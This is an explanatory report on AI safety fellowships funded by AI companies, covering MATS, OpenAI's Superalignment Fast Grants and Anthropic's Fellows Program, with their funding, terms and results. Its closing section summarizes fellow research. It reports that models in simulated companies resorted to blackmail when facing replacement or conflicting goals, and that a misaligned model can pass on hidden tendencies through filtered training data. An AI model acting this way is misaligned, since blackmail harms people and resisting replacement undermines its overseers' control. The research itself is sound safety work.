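# AI safety fellowships paid for by AI companies

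## How AI safety training is paid for, and why companies entered

An AI safety fellowship is a paid research placement, usually three to six months long, in which someone new to the field works on a project under an experienced mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. In the training pipeline, fellowships come between short courses and a first research job.

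For most of the field's history, philanthropists paid for AI safety training. Since 2023, the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have begun to pay for some of it too. This arrangement can look odd, because the fellows study the dangers of products that the sponsor sells, and some of them will later want a job, quite possibly at the sponsor. But the labs also have the models, the computers and many of the people competent to supervise the work, and people in a field that depends on a handful of donors have good reason to want more.

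### What a fellow gets

The largest program, by its own account, is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, put its size at 100 fellows twice a year. For the summer of 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks, a $12,000 compute budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager. The stipend is money to live on, while compute funding is money or credits for the computing power and model access that experiments need. Compute funding has since become the larger of the two. For the autumn round, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month in stipend and $8,000 a month in compute. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists $1,250 and $2,000 a week for the round that starts in January 2027. The weekly compute budget has therefore doubled since the summer, while the weekly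 stipend has stayed the same.

According to MATS's (2026) description for applicants, the first application form takes an hour or two. Applicants who advance face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, in a mix that depends on the mentor. In the opening weeks, the fellow and mentor agree on a project, and the fellow writes a research plan. A research manager, separate from the mentor, checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. At the end, the fellow presents a poster at a symposium. About three quarters of fellows then continue to a funded extension of six to twelve months, which requires the mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of the plan and poster. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program, so describing it as twelve weeks long understates both the time commitment and the cost.

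Everyone hopes a fellowship will produce a paper, and MATS counts more than 160 since late 2021. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 and puts small teams through a 13-week project, from conception to publication. ARENA, also in London, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches engineers the skills the research programs expect. Larkin cites a May 2026 roadmap that put acceptance rates at the selective full-time programs at roughly 3–10%.

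MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded an organization or research team. In an earlier call for applicants, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR. These are the program's own counts, and the total of 200 doesn't show how many alumni went to the labs because it also includes those at a government body and nonprofits. A narrower measure would be more useful for a company-funded fellowship, such as the sponsor hiring rate, which is the share of fellows who later take a job at the company that paid.

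### Who paid before, and what a bust looked like

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, was and still is the main funder of AI safety training. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave $2,047,268 for the third MATS cohort and another $1,240,840, in three grants, towards the fourth. Smaller funders also contributed. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put AI safety funding in 2024 at $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money came from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals, and gave $316,000 for MATS in June 2022.

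The crypto exchange FTX was another large donor for most of 2022. Its philanthropic arm opened the Future Fund in February, which set aside $30 million for AI safety, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarizing a Reuters report, says the fund's whole team resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably not honor its commitments. Some recipients tried to pay back their grants before anyone could order them to.

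The damage spread to funders that had no money in FTX. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* explained within days that if FTX's grantees came looking for a new donor, Open Philanthropy would get more applications and have to turn down a larger share. It paused most new commitments in the areas it called longtermist, including AI risk. Its staff then ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, sorted them into tiers, and worked out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that about 40% of its own past grantmaking in those areas, by dollars, would clear the new bar outright, and another 30% only under certain conditions. Its best single guess for the share that would clear the bar was 55%. The fall in Meta's share price also contributed to the higher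 bar. Funding was tighter because more people were competing for it, as Open Philanthropy still expected its total spending in these areas to stay flat or rise.

The cutbacks were harsher at the Long-Term Future Fund. In the fund's payout report, *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had raised their bar at the end of 2022, and that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, assuming their numerical ratings stayed consistent over time. This did not save enough, so they also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. In early July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month, while applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90. Bergal and colleagues blamed a general fall in funding for such work and did not single out FTX, though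 it is hard to see what else could have been the largest part of it.

According to that report, about 45% of the fund's 2022 money came from Open Philanthropy, so the two were far from independent sources for applicants. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had been setting stipends at roughly 30% below industry pay. He now wondered, without reaching a conclusion, whether the field should accept much lower stipends, and lose some people, in order to survive the next shock.

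The harm also seems to have been uneven. Open Philanthropy's grant for the third MATS cohort dates from November 2022, the same month as the pause. MATS, an established program with direct access to the largest remaining donor, kept going, while individuals who had applied to a small fund waited.

### The money now

By 2026 the shortage had turned into something close to its opposite. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a platform for small grants compiles and last updated on November 1, gives these sums for some of the main funders:

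| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M |

The sums cover all AI safety grantmaking, not just training. Manifund warns that many are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, so adding up the columns would give a misleading total.

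The right-hand column holds expectations, and they are not equally solid. Coefficient Giving's has a good deal behind it. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* forecast about $1 billion in AI grants for the year from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation alone. In September Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 by itself, with the year on track to pass $1 billion. (That series counts technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund instead adds up two of the funder's public grant lists, hence $409 million against $351 million for the same year.)

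The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is much less certain. Manifund estimated it, starting from a June 2026 statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". That category includes biological and cyber defense and the effects of AI on young people, as well as model safety. By November 1 the foundation had published neither a list of those grants nor a way to apply for one.

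The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 even though plenty of money was available. In *Closing the LTFF*, its managers wrote that they had better uses for their time and that the grants they liked best were often legally awkward. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that it had too few staff to investigate grants, so millions could go unspent for another year.

A reader of that complaint objected that MATS, among others, could easily use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied with several reasons why a good organization might still have a funding gap. One that is directly relevant to company funding is that grantees want a wider range of donors, and money from other donors is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.

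### Why the companies came in

The AI companies' first joint effort was too small to replace the funding lost when FTX collapsed in late 2022, although the timing suggests that they stepped in to do so. The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023, had a little over $10 million from four companies and several philanthropists combined, about a third of what FTX's fund had set aside for AI safety. Its stated purpose was to support research and independent evaluation of models, with no special mention of newcomers.

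Hiring is a more plausible motive. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, writes that AI safety researchers are few, demand for them is rising, and companies compete for them with pay and access to computing power. A fellowship lets a lab watch someone work for several months before making an offer. Waters also points to pressure from governments and regulators, who want developers to show that their systems are safe. OpenAI said it started its fellowship to support safety research and enlarge the pool of people able to do it. All of these motives could be true at once, and no public evidence shows how much each one mattered. Whatever the motive, outside fellows typically have no authority over what a company releases, and their findings are only advisory, according to Waters.

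Foundations can pay for compute, but AI companies can also lend out the engineers who built their models. MATS already had mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI while philanthropists were funding it. Compute now costs more than stipends, and a company that sells access to its models can cover a fellow's compute with credits, which presumably cost the company less than their list price.

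### Four forms of company support

A lab-run fellowship gets its money, mentors and topics from one frontier lab, even if a nonprofit handles the logistics. The main examples are the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship.

A company can instead give grants to students and academics, who do the work at their own institutions. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants of 2023–24 took this form. Firms that supply the labs have recently made similar offers. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, has promised $5 million for safety research and pays the researcher's institution, not the researcher. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents.

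AI companies' support for independent programs, in which a nonprofit chooses its own fellows and mentors, is harder to see because much of it is not cash. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex from OpenAI in March 2026, valued at an estimated $120,000. It also lists two cash gifts from Coefficient Giving in 2025, totaling about $15.5 million. Such a list leaves out the hours that lab employees spend as mentors, which may well be worth more than the software.

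Finally, several companies, governments or foundations can pay into a pooled fund and let a separate body choose the grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the company backers of the AI Safety Fund, alongside philanthropists such as Tallinn. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is larger, at over £27 million, and Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each backer put in. Some arrangements are both a pooled fund and a grant program for researchers. In 2026, for example, Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and two other funders in a funding call worth up to $10 million for work on the safety of many AI systems acting together.

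Google, Microsoft and Meta also run student and residency programs that could count as AI safety training under a broad definition. Google and its DeepMind unit place students on research teams for several months, on topics across AI. Some of that work concerns safety, though Waters observes that the programs are not always labeled that way. Microsoft and Meta fund outside research through academic partnerships, grants and residencies, often under the heading of responsible AI or reliability. These programs are mostly ordinary research recruitment. It would be a mistake to count all their places as safety training, because a student who spends a summer making a model faster may learn nothing about AI's risks.

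### Five questions for any program

"Company-funded" can describe anything from a program that receives a few software licenses to one that a lab fully controls, so readers learn little from the label alone. The answers to five questions are more informative.

1. Who pays, and for how long? A promise that covers one cohort does not cover the extension, where most of the research time may lie.
2. Who selects the people? An independent program may choose fellows whom a lab would pass over, including some who intend to criticize it.
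3. Who sets the topics? The formal answer can mislead, because fellows usually work out a project with their mentor, and the mentor may be a lab employee even where the program is independent.
4. Who controls publication? This matters most when the experiments rely on a model, or on facts about a model, that the company keeps private.
5. What remains if the company withdraws? FTX's grantees found that a donor's failure could put in doubt even money they had already received. A fellow whose stipend, mentor and model access all come from one lab would lose all three together.

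## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023-24

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team published its first paper on December 14. The same day, OpenAI launched the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program to fund outside work on the problem, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

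OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes two kinds of support. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million to spend over one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, the University of Technology Sydney's listing for its staff. Graduate students could apply for a one-year OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. The stipend comes to $6,250 a month, more than the $5,000 a month that MATS offered in autumn 2026. Applications closed on February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks.

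OpenAI changed the offer shortly before the launch. In a talk on December 9, Collin Burns, a researcher on the team, described $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the team's paper. According to a note on the transcript of the talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023), OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants. This was probably a better way to fund training, since a prize only helps people who can already afford to do the work.

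### Whose money it was

A commenter on Yadav's post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, wrote without citing a source that at least half of the funding came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, and that OpenAI was publicizing and administering it. OpenAI's announcement mentions only a partnership. *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch report, attributes "a portion" of the funding to Schmidt without giving a figure.

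The best available check is the tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit, which made the grants to American institutions. The nonprofit controlled the company at the time and has since become the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025) lists contributions of $5,023,159 in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024. The 2023 figure is about what one would expect if Schmidt had paid half of the $10 million in advance, but the return doesn't name the donor, and Schmidt could have paid some other way. The commenter's claim is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, at least half the money in the best-known early example of a frontier lab paying for outside safety research came from philanthropy.

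### Few strings, and not much supervision

Applicants did not need experience in alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), and OpenAI stressed that it was looking for people who were new to it. Grant recipients had to send OpenAI a short email every quarter, and OpenAI said in its FAQ that it expected them to publish their results or otherwise make them public.

The payment terms favored the researcher over the institution. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* capped university overhead at 10% of a project's direct costs, far below what American universities usually charge on federal grants. OpenAI hoped to pay students' compute money to them directly, so that they, not the university, would decide how to spend it. It aimed to transfer funds within a month of preliminary approval. It also published a standard grant agreement but expected to depart from it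 for universities, where the money would generally count as a gift. A gift usually gives the donor no contractual claim on the results. On paper, grantees had a good deal of freedom over publication, and neither the FAQ nor the policy mentions any right for OpenAI to review a paper first.

This hands-off approach also meant that the program did little teaching. OpenAI planned to invite grantees to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and to hold office hours, but it assigned no mentors. Students on the fellowship stayed at their own universities and depended on the supervision they had there, which is a limitation for someone new to alignment. The program was therefore much better suited to people who already knew how to do research than to beginners.

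OpenAI's staff alone reviewed the applications, chose the winners and gave final approval. Neither the FAQ nor the policy mentions an outside panel.

### The preferred topics

OpenAI named three directions that it particularly wanted to fund:

- Weak-to-strong generalization is the study of whether a capable model can learn the right behavior from a supervisor less capable than itself.
- Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, with a lie detector for AI as one possible use.
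- Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems on tasks too complex to check unaided.

It also listed honesty, adversarial robustness, evaluations and several other subjects, and said that the list was not complete.

All three directions address the same concern. Companies trained their chat models largely by having people rate the models' answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody can reliably judge a million lines of complicated code.

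Weak-to-strong generalization was the newest of the three and the subject of the team's paper. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. As Burns described it in his talk, the researchers first trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on a language task with correct answers, and it reached a little over 60% accuracy. They then trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, mistakes included. GPT-4 did clearly better than the small model, though still worse than a GPT-4 trained on the correct answers.

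The team then added a term to the training objective that encouraged the large model to be confident in its own answers, even where the small model disagreed. In the best cases, this raised the large model's accuracy above 80% when its weak teacher's was about 60%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) puts the typical result between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method didn't work on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, a task closer to the problem the team cared about. The experiment also differed from the future situation it represented, because a superhuman model might be very good at predicting human errors, and so more likely to imitate them than GPT-4 was to imitate GPT-2's. The team left both problems to others, and the grants were partly meant to pay people to work on them.

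The preferred topics closely matched the team's own agenda, and OpenAI was open about this. It announced the grants at the end of its post about the paper and said it was "especially excited" to support work on weak-to-strong generalization. Four of the post's eight listed authors (Burns, Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov) are also listed as contributors to the grants announcement. OpenAI also worked on scalable oversight itself. Its *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on using language models to find errors in code, thanks Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the team's two leaders, for "their vision of superalignment".

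Any funder with a research agenda tends to fund it, and interpretability had plenty of supporters outside OpenAI. But the list was based on the assumption that companies would build superhuman systems and that the problem was how to supervise them.

### Who got the grants

OpenAI funded 50 of about 2,700 applications, according to the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's *Research Highlight* and the University of Virginia's *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems*. That is an acceptance rate of about 1.9%. Even if every applicant had asked for the smallest grant available, the requests would have totaled about $270 million.

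OpenAI's program page doesn't list the winners, but the nonprofit's tax filing lists some of them. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a database for grant seekers, reproduces the filing's table of grants, which labels 14 of them "Superalignment Research Grant". These total $4.93 million. Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley received the most, at $950,000 each, less than half the advertised maximum of $2 million. Stanford received $524,000, Harvard $518,000 and Princeton $420,000. The other nine grants ranged from $102,000 to $250,000, and one of those went to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

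Kindora dates these grants to 2025, which is almost certainly a year too late. Its page shows the same revenue, spending and assets that ProPublica's *Openai Inc* gives for 2024. AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring* also dates the $1 million grant at the top of Kindora's table to 2024.

That leaves 36 of the 50 awards unexplained. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million, those 36 shared about $5.07 million, or roughly $141,000 each. This is close to the $150,000 of a student fellowship, so most of them may well have been fellowships. But this is only an inference from averages, and it would be wrong if the filing shows just the first installment of some larger grants. There is no public list of the student fellows, so nobody can work out how many later joined OpenAI.

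The universities described a few of the projects:

- Zhiyuan Li at TTIC and Sanjeev Arora at Princeton received a joint award in April 2024 to develop a theory of weak-to-strong generalization and design better algorithms for it.
- Yu Meng at Virginia received $200,000 to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistent labels, and how training data made by AI compares with data made by people.
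- Chien-Ju Ho at Washington University in St. Louis received $133,000 to find out when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* compares this to a chess beginner who learns more from a slightly better player than from a world champion.
- At Oxford, a grant paid for the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, who had written the core of the proposal himself, on the internal reasoning of language models.

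All four projects fall within or very near the three preferred topics. They are a small sample of the 50, and press offices chose them, but they give no sign that the longer list of other subjects had much influence. The sample is more encouraging about OpenAI's aim of bringing in new people. Li, for example, worked mainly on the mathematics of deep learning, and the grant gave him a reason to apply it to alignment.

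It is much harder to say what the money produced. The announcements describe only plans, and papers that credit the grant are hard to find. Some very likely exist, since OpenAI expected its grantees to publish, but its program page doesn't list any, and an outsider can't compare the $10 million with its results.

### After the team's end

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after founding it and about a month after Li and Arora's award. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Leike had both left, and that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". When OpenAI founded the team, it promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years.

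Its grantees seem to have fared better. The filing lists the 14 grants to American institutions for 2024, and two of the amounts match what Virginia and Washington University announced. The table doesn't give months, so OpenAI may have paid some of the money before the team ended. But the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) appeared on November 13, six months after the team ended, and treated the award as still valid. OpenAI therefore appears to have kept its promises at least to the universities. There is no public record of whether it paid the student fellows or recipients outside the United States.

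Longer grants were at greater risk of losing funding, because OpenAI had said it might pay some of them year by year, after a light review of progress. By 2025 the team whose agenda the grants followed no longer existed, and it isn't clear who at OpenAI would have done the reviews. No grantee seems to have complained publicly of a missed payment, which is weak evidence that OpenAI kept paying.

There is no sign of a second round. In September 2025, the application page for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants still listed February 18, 2024, as the only deadline.

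The program may have ended partly because the people who had championed it left. It had the Superalignment team's name and topics, and Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen", which suggests that it depended on a few people's effort. OpenAI had told students that the fellowship would run for one year at first and that it hoped to continue if things went well. By the time anyone could have judged the first year, Sutskever and Leike had been gone for many months.

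But the simpler explanation for the project grants is that OpenAI planned one round, held it and paid for it. It had announced a fixed sum with a single deadline, and had never promised a second round. The money also looks like a one-off. Contributions to the nonprofit almost stopped after the $5 million of 2023, and it ended 2024 with $14.7 million in assets. Another round of the same size would have used about two thirds of that, though the company could have added more.

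The departures probably matter more for the student fellowship, because it is the only part OpenAI said it hoped to continue. Even there, the only evidence is the timing, and OpenAI has given no public reason. OpenAI did later support other outside safety research. It contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and opened a new fellowship in 2026. Neither would have helped a doctoral student whose year of funding ended in 2025.

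## The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a fellowship in late 2024. At the top of the page was an endorsement from Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Collin Burns, who had presented OpenAI's weak-to-strong results, later appeared on Anthropic's list of possible mentors. Unlike the Fast Grants, the program provides a mentor. Anthropic also pays for several months of full-time work and supplies a choice of projects and a compute budget. The program is very probably the largest lab-run fellowship in AI safety.

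### From a pilot to more than 200 fellows

The program began in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Fellows would spend six months on safety research, starting in mid-March 2025. Anthropic did not promise a second cohort. It mainly wanted mid-career engineers and other technical people who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, which gave them some evidence that newcomers could contribute quickly. Anthropic hoped every fellow would finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

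Anthropic has changed the length of the Fellows Program. Fellows who started in October 2025 got about two months, in effect as a trial. Anthropic offered another four months to those whose work was going well, and planned to decide on these extensions in mid-December. It offered everyone in the May and July 2026 cohorts four months, with a possible extension, and has kept those terms since. It planned further cohorts for late September 2026 and January 2027.

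Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. MATS takes in about that many people every year, so it is still the larger program. But Anthropic started with about a dozen fellows, so its recent intake must be well above its average.

### How the program works

Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or experience with machine learning, and Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. They must be fluent in Python, the programming language most AI researchers use. They must already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

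Anthropic described the selection process in most detail for the October 2025 cohort:

1. The applicant sends in a form and names references, who give written feedback.
2. The applicant takes a 90-minute coding test in Python.
3. An interviewer sets further coding problems for 55 minutes, none of them about machine learning.
4. The applicant spends 15 minutes discussing research ideas with the leader of one of Anthropic's alignment teams.
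5. The applicant works on a small research project at home for five hours and then discusses it for half an hour. Anthropic calls the references at about the same time.

The tests and interviews take a little over eight hours in total. They measure programming ability much more thoroughly than knowledge of AI safety, which fits the aim of bringing in people from other fields. The 2026 process is broadly the same, but Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley, now manages the applications and interviews. Anthropic doesn't say in its postings who makes the final choice.

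New fellows then choose a project. Anthropic's mentors pitch their ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. In October 2025 Anthropic set aside the first week for this, with several group sessions and follow-up conversations. The projects come from a handful of areas:

- Scalable oversight and interpretability were also among the topics OpenAI preferred for its Fast Grants.
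- Adversarial robustness and AI control are about keeping a system safe when people attack it, or when it finds itself in situations its developers did not foresee.
- Model organisms are AI models in which researchers deliberately produce some kind of bad behavior, so that they can study how it arises.
- AI security covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and in defending against them.
- Model welfare is the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and what to do if they might.

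Fellows can choose their projects, but from a list that Anthropic's staff drew up, and Anthropic says the projects should fit its own research priorities. A fellow who wanted to study whether Anthropic should be training larger models at all, for example, would need to find a mentor willing to pitch something similar. Applicants to OpenAI's Fast Grants could write their own proposals, although OpenAI had made its preferences clear.

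Fellows mostly work outside Anthropic's systems. They primarily use open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and public APIs, which let any paying customer send requests to a company's models. Other researchers can therefore repeat the experiments without asking Anthropic for anything. However, most fellows don't get to look inside Anthropic's private models or see how it trains them, which is access only a frontier lab can provide. The mentors' time is therefore probably the main reason to choose this fellowship over another.

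Fellows can use a shared workspace in Berkeley or London, or work remotely from one of the three eligible countries. By the end, they should have produced public work, usually a paper.

### Employment, ownership and publication

Pilot fellows were not officially Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave more detail for the October 2025 cohort, saying that a "third-party talent partner" would employ the fellows. Such a firm, known as an employer of record, runs payroll and provides benefits while another organization directs the work. American fellows could get health insurance and a retirement plan this way, which grants to individuals rarely include. Anthropic still offers benefits that vary by country, but it doesn't name the legal employer in its 2026 postings for the program.

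Anthropic doesn't say in its calls for applicants who owns a fellow's code and results, or whether it may review a paper before publication. Those terms are presumably in the contract that fellows sign. They matter because an American employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their job, unless the contract provides otherwise, so fellows may not be free to publish their work. OpenAI, by contrast, published a standard agreement for its Fast Grants.

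Anthropic's actual practice is more reassuring. The company tells fellows to aim for a public result, most of them have published one, and some of those results reflect badly on Claude. A company also has little reason to demand secrecy about work on open models. A formal review might add little anyway, since a mentor who helps write a paper will read it before it is published. Still, nothing in Anthropic's public terms would protect a fellow whose findings the company wanted to hold back.

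### What a fellow costs

Fellows in the United States currently receive $3,850 a week. Over four months, or about 17 weeks, the stipend comes to about $65,450, in line with Built In's figure of a "little more than $65,000". Anthropic also provides roughly $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over the program. The stipend and compute total about $125,000 per fellow, not counting benefits, the workspace and the mentor's time.

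The program is expensive by the standards of the field. Its stipend is about three times the $1,250 a week that Larkin lists for the MATS round starting in January 2027, and its stipend and compute together come to more than twice the combined MATS figure. Living standards differ less than these figures suggest, because MATS has also provided housing and meals.

The true cost is presumably lower for fellows' use of Claude, which Anthropic can provide for less than the list price, though the company pays in full when a fellow rents computers elsewhere to run an open model. Mentors' time raises the cost. If a mentor's time is worth $500,000 a year, the top of the range that Anthropic now offers senior visitors, and each fellow takes up half a day of it a week, mentoring adds about $16,000 per fellow. Nobody outside the company knows the real number of hours, and a conscientious mentor could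 easily spend more.

Anthropic has probably spent less than $25 million (200 times $125,000) on the program so far, but it could well have spent more than the $10 million that OpenAI and Schmidt put into the Fast Grants. The $125,000 figure doesn't apply to earlier cohorts, which had different terms. In October 2025 the American stipend was $2,100 a week, so a fellow would have received about $18,000 for two months or $55,000 for six. Anthropic also promised those fellows money for compute but didn't say how much. It raised the weekly stipend by 83% for the 2026 cohorts.

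### How many publish, and how many stay

Anthropic has described the program's results in three slightly different ways. All the figures are its own.

| Source of the figure | Publication | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety postings for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 80% produced papers "in our previous cohorts" | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Reinforcement learning posting for late September 2026 | Over 80% produced papers in "one of our earlier cohorts" | 25–50% received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort |
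| Program page, autumn 2026 | Over 65% of all fellows published work | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined |

The 80% figure almost certainly describes the first cohort. Anthropic was already using it when applications closed in January 2026, when many of the fellows who had started in October were still midway through their projects. Anthropic later attributed the figure to a single early cohort instead of "our previous cohorts", so 80% may not be the program's normal rate.

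The best current figure is therefore the 65%, which covers everyone. It doesn't necessarily mean that fellows have become less productive. "Produced papers" may include drafts that never appeared, while "published work" may include things shorter than a paper. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and a fast-growing program always has many of them. But Anthropic may also have had more trouble finding good projects and attentive mentors for 200 people than for 15. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic could settle the matter by giving the rate for each cohort a year after it ended.

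The job figures also need careful reading, because some fellows turn down offers. The share who get an offer varies widely between cohorts, from 25% to 50%. The sponsor hiring rate, the last figure in the table, is over 35%, and Anthropic specifies that these fellows joined to work full-time on AI safety. If past cohorts account for nearly all of the 200 fellows, that is around 70 people. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into safety work at other organizations, but it gives no number. The question of how much the hiring rate should worry people who want independent researchers applies to the whole field, not just this program.

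It is also hard to know how much credit the program deserves. People who can pass eight hours of tests and interviews would often have done well elsewhere, and no one has compared the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### Three results

The papers are better evidence of what the funding produced. Anthropic lists several, and three of them give a fair idea of the range.

**Subliminal learning.** AI developers often train one model on text written by another. The fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le and several colleagues studied what else the new model might pick up from this training. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who leads a separate research nonprofit.

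In the best-known experiment, the researchers had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student came to prefer owls as well, although the numbers had no apparent connection to them. A misaligned teacher could also pass on harmful tendencies through data that looked harmless, even after the researchers rigorously filtered it.

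The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model, the general model from which a developer makes more specialized versions. The data therefore seem to carry traces that affect only a network with the same starting point, since a student of any kind should have been able to learn from a hidden message about owls. A company that trains on the output of an unrelated model should not face this problem. But developers routinely use one version of a model to produce training data for another, and they can't rely on reading or filtering the data to catch what passes between them.

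**Open-source attribution graphs.** The fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on interpretability with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. An attribution graph is a diagram of some of the steps a language model took to reach a particular output. Its main elements are features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that seem to correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a country or a tone of voice. Lines show which features influenced which others.

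Suppose a model correctly names the currency of the country where the Louvre is. The graph might show a feature for France between the question and the word "euro". That is only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, and a researcher can use the tool to test it by changing the feature's value and running the model again. If the answer stays the same with the France feature turned off, the hypothesis was wrong or incomplete.

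The fellows released their tools publicly, so researchers elsewhere can trace these steps, label the graphs and run such tests on the models that the software supports. Anthropic says that the graphs show only some of a model's steps, so a researcher who finds a clear path through one may still have missed others. The project's value also depends on how much other people use it. Even so, it is a good example of how a lab-run fellowship can help people outside the lab.

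"Agentic Misalignment" tested 16 leading models from several companies, including Anthropic. The fellows put each model in a simulated company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone, and gave it a reason to act against that company. In some versions the company was about to replace the model, and in others the model's goal conflicted with the company's.

Models from different companies resorted to harmful behavior in these situations, including blackmail, which makes it hard to blame one company's training methods. The results are much less informative about how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The researchers built the situations to put the models under pressure, and a real workplace would seldom combine a threat of replacement with material for blackmail. Still, the work showed clearly that the behavior is possible, and Anthropic published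 it even though its own models were among those that did badly.

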